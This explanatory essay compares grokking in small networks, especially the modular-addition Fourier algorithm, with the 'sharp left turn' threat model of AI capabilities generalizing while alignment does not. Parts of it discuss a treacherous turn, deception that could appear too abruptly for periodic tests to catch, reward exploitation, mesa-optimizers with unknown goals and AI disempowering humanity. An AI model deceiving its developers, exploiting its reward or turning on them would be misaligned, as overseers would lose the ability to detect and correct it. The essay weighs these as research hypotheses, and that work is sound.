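# Grokking as a model of sudden capability gain: one task versus many domains

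## Grokking, the sharp left turn and why they are compared

In grokking, a neural network gets its training examples right early on but keeps failing on examples it has not seen. Long after training seems to have stalled, it starts getting those right too, often suddenly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this, in tiny networks that did arithmetic. The sharp left turn is a feared event in the development of far more capable systems, in which an AI's abilities extend to many subjects outside its training but its alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its developers intend) does not. Nobody has observed one. People who worry about it have looked for small, observable things that resemble it, and grokking is an obvious candidate.

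The sharp left turn obviously differs from grokking in that it involves getting better at many tasks rather than one. How much this weakens the comparison depends on what happens in each case.

### Weights, test data and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are random too. Training adjusts the weights without anyone writing down the rule that the network ends up computing. A program feeds the network examples with known answers, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each change is called a step, and a full pass through the examples is called an epoch.

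A network with enough weights can reach low loss on its training data by simply storing the answers. Developers therefore keep some examples, called test data or held-out inputs, out of training and use them only as a check. A network generalizes if it does well on the test data, and has overfitted if it does well only on the training data. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) explains that engineers usually track the loss on both sets and stop training once the test loss begins to rise. Stopping at that point is presumably one reason grokking went unnoticed for so long.

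Methods that discourage overfitting are called regularization. The most relevant one here is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In its usual form, it adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss that training minimizes, so each weight shrinks toward zero unless a larger value helps fit the examples.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, built a toy example of grokking. They trained a small network to report whether the first three digits in a random string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. At first the network put large weights on all thirty digits, which let it fit its fixed set of 1,200 training strings without finding the rule. Weight decay, which in this case penalized the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares, gradually shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant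 digits. When the last of those weights had nearly vanished, accuracy on new strings rose sharply.

The delay depended on training settings such as weight decay. With too little weight decay, the network memorized the training data but never generalized. With more, it memorized first and generalized later, and with more still, it generalized without a delay. Beyond that, it learned nothing. Grokking occurs between the settings where the network fails to generalize and those where it generalizes right away, so a training run that shows it is slightly unusual.

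A circuit is a set of a network's weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who has worked on explaining grokking, told Filan (2024), host of the podcast AXRP, that he and his co-authors borrowed the word from earlier research, where it means a "computational subgraph" of the network. The usual explanation of grokking involves a memorizing circuit, which stores individual training answers, and a generalizing circuit, which computes the answer by a rule. Varma expects the two to share many of the same weights, but he says that how they coexist inside a real network is still poorly understood.

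### The discovery

Power and colleagues at OpenAI were studying how small networks fill in tables of binary operations, which are rules that combine two things into a third, such as addition. Each table contained every possible equation for one operation. The team showed a network some of the equations and tested whether it could complete the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku.

Most of the tables came from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 11 plus 2 is 1. The best-known example is division modulo 97. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 times 2 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The full table has about 9,300 equations, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols were numbers.

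The network, a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with about 400,000 weights, got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved until around step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. An ordinary experiment would have ended long before that. According to Quanta Magazine, the original discovery was an accident: a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run, and automatic tests picked up the unexpected accuracy. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed. That meaning goes beyond what the curves show, which is a late recovery from overfitting.

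Power and colleagues also found late generalization with operations other than division. They tried about a dozen, including the composition of permutations (ways of reordering five objects), and late generalization was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. The delay grew steeply near the lower limit. For permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing another 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. On some operations the network never generalized. For one cubic expression, it only memorized the training equations, even when trained on 95% of the table.

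Weight decay helped the most of the training variations the researchers compared, more than halving the amount of data the network needed relative to most of the alternatives. They deliberately left it out of the famous million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

### The standard experiment

Most later discussion rests on a simpler version, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues chose for *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) because they wanted to reverse-engineer the trained network. The task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, form the training data, and the rest form the test set.

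The network is a transformer with a single layer. It is trained for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay, and each epoch is a single step because every update uses the whole training set. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reaches 100%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stays low until around 10,000 epochs, then climbs to nearly 100%. The same thing happened from five different random starting points, and with other prime numbers and other versions of the architecture. The network ends up using a real method for modular addition, based on rotations around a circle, which Nanda and colleagues were able to identify from the weights. This small experiment is so influential in arguments about much bigger systems because there are very few other cases where anyone has been able to say exactly what a network computes after a jump in performance.

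Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they removed regularization, but the million-step run of 2022 grokked without weight decay. That run was 25 times as long, which may partly explain the difference. Some researchers also argue that quirks of the training procedure can act as a hidden form of regularization.

Researchers still dispute the cause of the delay. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews several competing explanations and the evidence against them. In one popular account, networks generalize when their weights reach a favourable range of sizes, which weight decay helps them do, but one experimenter has produced grokking with a penalty that pushed the weights to grow. Grokking itself is well established, and researchers have reproduced it in other architectures and, with suitable settings, on images, text and tabular data.

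### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that capabilities generalize better than alignment does, which he considered one of the central technical problems of alignment. He guessed that some team would eventually have an AI that performs well far outside its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. At the same time, he wrote, its alignment would prove shallow and fail to carry over, for reasons related to a pull toward effective thinking that has no counterpart for good aims. He thought this could happen without the system first rewriting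 itself into something smarter, as humans outstripped chimpanzees without doing so. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the forum LessWrong summarizes the idea as capabilities generalizing across many domains as an AI trains, while the alignment properties of earlier stages fail to generalize.

### How the two came together

People compare grokking with the capability side of the sharp left turn, the part about what the system can do. The loss of alignment has no counterpart in grokking, because a network that adds numbers modulo 113 has no aims in the relevant sense and so has no alignment to lose.

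Grokking was first associated with an AI system turning on its makers. Varma told Filan that an alignment researcher in 2021 had two reasons to care about grokking. It was a confusing fact about deep learning, which researchers needed to understand better. It also looked like a network that behaved normally, then "suddenly understood something" and generalized very differently. Filan asked whether the worry was about a network that plays nice and then realizes it should take over the world, and Varma agreed. He called the similarity superficial and said he was interested in grokking for the first reason.

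That kind of scenario is closer to what alignment researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. One participant in an online discussion of warning signs from AI insisted that a sharp left turn is different. They said that it happens during training and is a change in what the system can do, and that the closest things to it so far are grokking and the formation of induction heads.

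Induction heads are small circuits in language models. When a word reappears in a text, they make the model more likely to predict whatever followed it the last time. They form within a fairly short stretch of training, and the model's error drops at the same time. Unlike grokking on modular addition, this happens in real language models, and the skill is useful on nearly any text.

The forum post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* relays a speculation from Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who analyzed the inner workings of a grokking network in 2022, before the fuller study of 2023. They suggest that large models may go through many small jumps all the time, at different moments, and that the smooth curve of their overall loss may be the sum of these jumps. Pearce and colleagues also raise the possibility that the largest models grok many things at different speeds.

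Nanda and Lieberum did not think that grokking as such mattered much for large models. A model like GPT-3 rarely trained on the same passage twice, which leaves little room for memorizing first and generalizing later. But they took their results as a hint that abrupt changes are common whenever a circuit forms. If so, dangerous capabilities such as deception might also appear abruptly. Developers who test for deception at intervals during training are relying on the model going through a stage when it deceives badly, and there might be no such stage. Nanda and Lieberum called this highly speculative, and noted that a capability like deception may depend on many circuits and so still develop gradually. The 2023 paper is more restrained but makes a similar connection in its opening, where Nanda and colleagues present grokking as a case study in emergence, the appearance of new abilities as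 models grow or train for longer. One risk of emergence they give is that a model only 30% larger can begin to exploit flaws in its reward.

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* goes further and considers a system that has memorized a long list of correct actions in a complicated environment. A circuit that plans toward a goal might reproduce some of those actions with a much simpler mechanism. Regularization would then favour the planner, first in the few situations where it matches the list and later in more of them, until it controls most of the system. But training would have selected the planner only for matching the list, so nobody knows what it would pursue in other situations.

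The commenter LawrenceC replied that work on grokking doesn't provide a mechanism for this, because the setups that produce grokking differ substantially from how developers train large language models. He thought the work did offer a more modest lesson, that simple, general solutions often exist but don't work until many parts of the network fit together.

Researchers outside the alignment debate also differ on how far the results of small experiments generalize. Eric Michaud of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that grokking is a good "model organism" for deep learning, as the fruit fly is for biology. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything neural networks now do.

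There are two competing views of what a model of the sharp left turn must explain. One is that it must explain how an AI becomes good at subjects outside its training. A grokking network only becomes good at the rest of the task it was already learning, so on this view grokking is a model of something else, however sudden the improvement. The other view is that the number of tasks is incidental. A grokking network gives the same correct answers on its training data before and after the change, but a different circuit comes to produce them, and the network's behaviour on unseen inputs changes as a result. If a sudden gain in capability would come from a similar replacement, then grokking shows the important part of the process in a network small enough to analyse in detail.

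## What it means to generalize to unseen inputs of one task

How narrow grokking is depends on how new the test inputs are. In the standard experiment, addition modulo 113, this is easy to count.

### What the test contains

The training set contains 3,831 of the table's 12,769 pairs, or 30%, and the other 8,938 are held out. Each number comes first in about 34 training pairs, out of a possible 113, and comes second in about as many. The chance that a given number never comes first in training is roughly 0.7 to the power 113, or about 3 in 10^18. Each answer, such as 37, is also shared by 113 pairs, about 34 of which are in the training set.

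The test therefore contains only new combinations of familiar symbols. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this kind of generalization, to new combinations of data within a fixed task, from generalization to new tasks.

Some of the held-out pairs are barely new. Addition gives the same result in either order, so if 50 + 100 is in the training set, a network that learns it and treats the two positions alike can also answer 100 + 50. This applies to about 2,660 of the held-out pairs, but the other 6,280 or so require more than this symmetry.

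The training pairs determine the held-out answers only because modular addition is regular. Suppose the training set contains 99 + 20 = 6, 100 + 20 = 7 and 99 + 50 = 36. Replacing 99 with 100 increases the answer from 6 to 7, so it should also increase 36 to 37, which gives 100 + 50 = 37. This inference assumes that the replacement has the same effect whatever the other number is. If someone had filled in the table at random, that assumption would be false, and training on the known entries would not help predict the missing ones.

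### The Fourier algorithm

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds numbers using rotations around circles. They call this three-step method Fourier multiplication.

The first step turns numbers into angles. The network's first set of weights, the embedding, assigns each symbol a list of 128 values. After grokking, these values mostly encode the sine and cosine of certain angles. In the simplest version, the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, 360/113 or about 3.19 degrees apart, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3.

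The second step adds the angles. The network has only their sines and cosines to work with, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the example, the angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 117.9 degrees because a full turn is 360. A full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so no separate subtraction step is needed.

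The third step gives each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the difference between c's angle and the total, and selects the answer with the highest score. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the difference is zero. Here that happens at 37, whose angle is 117.9 degrees. This is the correct answer, because 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113.

A single slow circle would be fragile, because 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 37. The network avoids this with faster circles, on which each number sits k times as far around. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that faster rotation sharpens the peak at the right answer but also creates additional peaks. With k = 14, neighbouring numbers are 44.6 degrees apart and the score of 38 drops to 0.71, but eight such steps almost make a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998.

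The solution is to add up the scores from several circles whose false peaks fall in different places. The main network in the study uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the scores for 100 + 50 if all five count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network:

| Circle | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| k = 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
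| k = 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| k = 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| k = 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer does better than 53 and its mirror image 21, which is equally far from 37 on the other side.

There is good evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from its computation, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8, so the part of the outputs that the sum left out was apparently noise.

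Other networks learn variants of the same method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons used all 11 frequencies available for that modulus. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the neurons at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their signals.

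### Where the algorithm stops working

The score of an answer c depends only on the difference between a + b and c, so the correct answer outscores the next-best answer by the same amount for every pair, and 100 + 50 is no harder than 1 + 1. The calculation doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training set, so once every number has its place on the circles, the algorithm works for all 12,769 pairs.

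But the network needs to learn a place for each number. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) describes how such networks look up a separate vector for each symbol in a matrix that they adjust during training. If the developers left out every equation in which 70 is one of the numbers to be added, no training example would move its initially random vector toward the correct angles. Weight decay would shrink the vector by 0.1% per step in the standard setup, so after 40,000 steps it would be practically zero and the network couldn't use it to compute sums.

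The network can't fairly be faulted for this, because the symbols are arbitrary and even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell what an unknown one stands for. The reasoner could identify the symbol from a single equation such as 70 + 1 = 71, but the network would need more training to use that equation.

Changing the modulus is a fairer test, because a person who understands clock arithmetic can switch from 113 to 97 immediately. The network can't, since its input contains only the two numbers and an equals sign, with no place to specify a new modulus, and the spacing of 360/113 degrees is built into its weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) makes the same point algebraically, describing the embeddings that solve the task as functions defined on the numbers modulo P, where P is the modulus used in training.

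For 60 + 50, the network would answer 110, but the correct answer modulo 97 is 13. It would still get 4,753 of the 9,409 pairs in the modulo-97 table right, slightly more than half, because their sums are below 97 and neither modulus changes them. It would get every other pair wrong.

Developers could train a new network on a new modulus, and Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm with other primes. The algorithm is general, but each trained network implements it for only one modulus. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding. This seems right for the one table the network learns, but a person who understood the principle could also change the modulus.

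### Is this interpolation?

"Interpolation" has at least two technical meanings, and neither supports the complaint that grokking is unimpressive because the network merely interpolates, or fills in gaps between training examples.

In one sense, a network interpolates if it fits its training data perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network can do this by memorizing the data or by learning the rule. The network in the standard experiment interpolates in this sense both before and after it groks.

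The other sense is geometric. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For three points on a page, it is the triangle between them, including its edges.

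To apply this to modular addition, we need to write the pairs as points. The usual way, which *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) also uses, is to give each number 113 slots, with a 1 in the slot for that number and a 0 in the rest. A pair is then a list of 226 values with exactly two 1s. A held-out pair such as 100 + 50 cannot be a weighted average of training pairs, because the average would have 1s in the same two slots only if every pair that contributes to it had 100 first and 50 second. The only such pair is 100 + 50 itself, which is not in the training set.

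None of the 8,938 held-out pairs is in the convex hull of the training pairs, because all the pairs are corners of a product of two simplices (higher-dimensional versions of triangles), and a corner is never an average of other corners. Under the convex-hull definition, the network is therefore extrapolating both when it fails the test early in training and when it passes later. A pair containing a symbol that never appeared in training would also count as extrapolation, so the definition doesn't measure how new an input is.

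Balestriero and colleagues argue that in spaces of more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall in the convex hull of the training data, so the hull is a bad guide to whether a network will generalize. One of their examples is a high-dimensional cube, where each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether test examples lie in the convex hull of the training examples depends on which layer you examine. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most of them do. Even there, closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being in the hull did.

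Something similar is true of the Fourier algorithm. Ideally, the inputs to the output weights depend only on the modular sum. At that stage 100 + 50 is represented by the same point as the 34 or so training pairs whose answer is 37, so it is inside the hull, and the hard part of the task is computing that representation.

### Coverage

A more useful measure is a test input's coverage, the extent to which its parts appeared in training, even if their combination did not. A random test on the addition table has full coverage, while a test with a symbol absent from training does not.

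Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define coverage more strictly. They call two input fragments equivalent if the training data contain at least k cases where one is swapped for the other, and the output stays the same in all of them. An input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. They define pattern matching as generalizing within this coverage.

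Researchers tested the idea on tasks made of random lookup tables. In one task, the first table combined two symbols into a hidden third symbol, and the second table combined that with another symbol to give the answer. There were 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples. A transformer learned test inputs faster when there was more evidence for the swaps those inputs required. On inputs outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 50, however long it trained.

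None of the held-out pairs in modular addition is covered under the strict definition. Replacing one number with a different one, such as 99 with 100, always changes the answer, so no two numbers are equivalent. A learner that relied only on pattern matching would therefore be unable to generalize beyond its training pairs.

The grokking network gets nearly all the others right, so it must be doing something else. Chang and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms that could work outside the coverage. One relies on properties that a function has for all inputs, such as giving the same result when two inputs are swapped. They used random tables to rule out such properties. The Fourier algorithm seems to rely on a property of this kind, since it depends on the circular structure of modular addition. This is evidence that grokking is more than a slightly better lookup table, although the generalization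 is all within one task.

### When the test is not random

Training on every number does not guarantee that a network will generalize to unseen pairs. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) repeated a grokking experiment on addition modulo 59, but held out a square with a side of 16 from the middle of the addition table instead of a random selection of pairs. The training set still contained every number and covered 92% of the table, compared to 80% with the random selection. The network reached 100% test accuracy with the random selection. With the square, accuracy still rose after the network had overfitted, but in all five runs the network kept getting answers wrong in parts of the square.

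Hu and colleagues found the same with GPT-2, an early language model, when they fine-tuned it on addition modulo 113 and left out a square of 441 pairs around the centre of the table. The model answered correctly near the edge of the square and failed further in. They conclude that the networks rely on similar cases from training, and that even the systematic algorithms found in grokking depend on such cases being in the training data.

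I would be careful about what "similar" means here.

GPT-2 had already learned from ordinary text, so it could treat the numbers in the missing square as similar in size. The small networks can't, because they start from random weights and receive arbitrary symbols. Multiplying every number by 5 modulo 59 still gives an addition table, but it scatters the missing square across the table. A fresh network can't distinguish the two versions, so it should do equally badly on both. In both versions, the training set never combines one particular group of numbers with another.

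Tests on ordinary addition can be too easy when the examples are split at random. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) studies two-digit sums written as separate digits. With a random split, a simple procedure gets every test sum right by collecting the rules for single digits and carries from the training examples. It fails when the split withholds certain digit pairs or carries from training. This shortcut isn't available in modular addition with one symbol per number, because there are no digits to reuse.

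A theorem by Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, helps explain why the random test and the square differ. It applies to rules that depend on only a few features of the input. With enough training examples, such a rule that fits the data will also work on a new distribution, as long as the new distribution matches the training distribution on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use. The distributions can differ in any other way. For example, a classifier that ignores the top-left pixel of a photo will still tell cats from dogs when that pixel changes colour.

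A sum depends on both numbers, so the training and test distributions have to match on pairs of numbers. A random split meets this condition, but leaving a square out of the addition table does not, because training never samples pairs from that square. Matching distributions is not enough, though, because before the network groks, it fits all its training pairs and still fails on randomly chosen test pairs. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a limited class of rules and enough examples to rule out every bad one, and a network that can memorize the whole training set is not limited in this way.

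### Grokking relative to a distribution

All this suggests that a claim that a network has grokked should specify the inputs. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) defines grokking relative to an evaluation distribution, which is a set of possible test inputs with a probability for each. The memorization time is the first moment when the training loss falls to some small value ε. The grokking time is the first moment from then on when accuracy under the evaluation distribution reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable error rate. Delayed grokking occurs if the grokking time is finite and much later than the memorization time.

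Since the grokking time depends on the distribution of test inputs, one training run can have several grokking times. In the standard experiment, which tests on random held-out pairs, the network groks some time after 10,000 epochs. The same network never groks if we test it on pairs whose sum is at least 97 and grade the answers modulo 97.

Amir proves that a single training run can generalize under one distribution and fail under another, and gives conditions that guarantee this outcome. Under the first distribution, training has to move the model's outputs far enough in the right direction to reduce the error. Under the second, the model has to start out clearly wrong on many inputs, and training has to change its outputs on those inputs too little to correct them.

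The second condition comes from a counting argument. Suppose that for 60% of the test inputs, some wrong answer initially scores at least 2 points more than the right one. Correcting any of these answers requires a squared change in the outputs of at least 2. If the average squared change over the whole distribution is at most 0.2, then at most 10% of the inputs can change that much, so at least 50% of the answers remain wrong, however well the training went.

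Amir also gives a toy example with two test inputs and a single weight, which training moves from 0 toward 1. The first input's score rises with the weight, and the model goes from getting that input wrong to getting it right. The second input's score doesn't depend on the weight, so the model keeps getting it wrong. Final accuracy is 100% on a distribution that contains only the first input and 0% on one that contains only the second, even though the training run, and everything one could measure about it from the training data, is the same in both cases. The example is almost trivial and lacks the delay typical of grokking, but it does show selective generalization.

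Amir concludes from a similar example that no formula based only on the training loss, the size of the weights and several other properties of the training process can predict, for every evaluation distribution, when the network will reach a given accuracy. The prediction also requires knowing how the test inputs relate to the training inputs. In modular addition this relation is unusually simple, because the same rule and the same 113 symbols apply to both.

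## What it means for capability to extend to new domains

In grokking, the held-out sums follow the same rule as the training sums, but physics and bioengineering share no obvious rule with the tasks developers train an AI on. Anyone who expects skill to carry over to these fields has to explain why it would.

### Soares's argument

Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. An AI that learns to play a strategy game, fix software and steer a simulated robot must, in all three cases, form accurate beliefs and work out which actions will have the effect it wants. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic. A few simple laws account for countless facts about pooling and sharing apples, so someone who knows the laws doesn't have to learn each fact separately. Soares thinks that a similarly simple structure underlies good reasoning about any subject.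 He calls this structure an attractor well, meaning that systems with very different training tend to arrive at it.

The well leaves open which goal the reasoning serves, which is why Soares doesn't expect alignment to follow.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Besides the moon landing, he points out that humans, with the help of machines, now far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. He calls this the one real example we have of intelligence developing, and in it the performance curves turned sharply upward. He mentions hearing replies that natural selection is a clumsy optimizer, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, and that the real cause may have been culture, which an AI could not invent a second time. He declines to argue with these replies in that post, so his argument depends heavily on a single case whose cause is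 disputed.

The well is a conjecture. Soares gives no way to measure how close a system is to it, and he thinks a system can do impressive things after moving only a short way into it, since humans outdo chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills without being especially rational in any absolute sense. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance.

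A grokking network goes from storing sums to computing them, so it resembles a small version of the process Soares illustrates with arithmetic. But the Fourier algorithm inside the trained network applies to only one task, while the lessons Soares has in mind matter because they apply to many.

### Separating the claims

In 2022 four alignment researchers, Varma among them, split the threat into claims that people can accept or reject separately:

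- **Claim 1:** An AI's capabilities generalize far. It performs well in new domains that its training did not optimize for, and nobody has to tune it for them.
- **Claim 1a (optional):** Its capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** This happens in a discrete transition, as opposed to continuously.
- **Claim 2:** Alignment techniques that worked before the transition fail during it.
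- **Claim 3:** Humans can't step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't solve the new alignment problem fast enough.

Claim 1 is essential to the threat because nobody is going to train an AI to disempower humanity. If an AI becomes able to do so, the ability must come from training on something else. The optional claims make the situation more dangerous, but Claim 1 could be true without them, for example if an AI mastered forty new fields one after another over ten years. Grokking is abrupt, as in Claim 1b, but it is not an example of Claim 1. Whether Claim 2 is the most important part of the threat is a separate dispute.

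The four researchers also proposed mechanisms, suggesting that capabilities will generalize far if the system does much of its learning and reasoning outside the training process, in the way that human culture develops outside the genes and much faster. The system might search through possible plans internally, reason about how to think better, or delegate work to other AIs. It might write documents for its own later use, and so improve faster than training improves it. Developers might give it a lasting memory, in which knowledge builds up until it passes some critical point. Or they might try to limit its memory and fail, because its outputs change the world and information about those outputs returns in later inputs. A good explanation of how to reason step by step might even let the system do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it once needed for a day's worth.

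Training might find a general learning algorithm that replaces a collection of domain-specific heuristics. This looks much more like grokking than the other proposed mechanisms do, because a new mechanism takes over from an old one. For example, a system might have different rules of thumb for chess, tax law and chemistry, each of which training has to improve separately. A procedure that could learn any subject from a few examples would make all of them unnecessary, and would also work on subjects that weren't in the training data. Unlike the Fourier algorithm, which only does addition, this procedure could learn new tasks. Most of the other proposed mechanisms don't replace anything inside the network, and several could operate without any change to its weights.

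The researchers suggest that a bottleneck could explain Claim 1b. A system's skills might improve steadily, but most would be of little use until it gained one particular skill, which would make the others much more effective all at once. Their main example is situational awareness, where the system comes to understand that it is an AI and how its training and deployment work, and can plan accordingly. Another is a prompt that brings out an ability the model already had.

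### Was the human jump a special case?

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that the jump in human capability had a cause that is missing from AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes carry over, and selection changes those very slowly.

Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step that evolution takes. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, some of this learning accumulated instead of being lost. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, the speedup came from keeping a small part of the learning that brains were already doing, not from a sudden improvement in the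 individual brain.

AI developers don't leave nearly that much learning unused. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than creating millions of learners and deleting each one. Researchers have experimented with nesting one learning process inside another, and one well-known method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one. That is far less than a factor of a billion, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

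Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research themselves or gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects gains made this way to be less abrupt and less general than humanity's were. He argues that humans became good at so many things because science kept widening the range of what each generation could learn from. The human example therefore gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in breadth without broader data.

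If Pope is right about the cause, the human case is no longer evidence for Claim 1b. It is still some evidence for Claim 1, because people master fields that played no part in selecting their ancestors. But they do so by studying, so the human case is a doubtful precedent for an AI that is good at a new field from the start.

### A system that keeps learning

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but thinks Pope leaves out most of what drove humans' rapid progress. Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the human brain might behave, divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on the ones that survived. Pope's argument is mostly about how ideas spread. He argues that humans share ideas far more efficiently than other animals do, and that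 language models already have access to those ideas, so the big jump has already happened. Byrnes replies that a system that also selected and accumulated ideas would be a much bigger change.

Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AI systems can do something similar where there is an external way to check their results. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could use the rules of the game to determine who had won, and an AI that looks for proofs can use a program that checks them. But people built up mathematics for centuries without proof checkers, and no such check exists for economics, law or military strategy. Byrnes credits human progress in these areas to discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible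 and fit together. Discernment works in any field and improves with practice.

In early 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have the full cycle to any significant degree. A model could detect a mistake during a conversation, but it couldn't permanently revise its knowledge, as a scientist does when giving up a belief. He expected that later systems would be able to do this.

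Byrnes sees the sharp left turn as the point when AIs begin to run this cycle by themselves. Their capabilities would extend to new domains because the method is the same everywhere, just as the scientific method worked for physics in the 17th century and works for biotechnology now. He fears for alignment because each discovery would also put the AIs in situations their developers had never tested. Experiments can show that a belief is false, but nothing comparable shows that a goal is bad. He would bet that the turn takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

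On Byrnes's reading, a test of Claim 1 should look for the ability to master new domains unaided. A system that fails a bioengineering exam today might still be dangerous if it could master the subject on its own. Another might pass every exam because its training data covered all the material, but be unable to go beyond it.

### A ladder of scope

The word "generalization" can mean anything from solving a sum left out of training to working in a new science, so it helps to grade generalization by how much of what a test requires was missing from training. The table uses a network that adds modulo 113 as its example.

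| Rung | What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | The combination of familiar symbols | 100 + 50, after other sums with 100 and with 50 |
| New symbols or sizes | A symbol, or the length of the input | Sums with 70, after training without it, or sums of three numbers |
| Recombined skills | The way in which familiar operations fit together | (a + b) × c, after separate training on addition and multiplication |
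| New function of the same family | The rule itself | Addition modulo 97 |
| New domain | The inputs, the rules and the knowledge needed | Translating French |

At every rung, the developers give the system no further training for the test. If the system studies the new material on its own, that still counts as extending to a new domain, because most of the proposed mechanisms for Claim 1 work this way.

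The rungs aren't necessarily in order of difficulty, since a person handles a new modulus better than an unexplained symbol. The network in the standard grokking experiment succeeds on the first rung, but Soares's argument is about the last one.

### What is new to a language model?

If a new domain has to be one that training did not touch at all, it is hard to find one for testing today's language models. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes physics and bioengineering textbooks as well as discussions of tax law and car repair. This trains them at least a little on all of those subjects, so almost nothing that people have written about counts as new.

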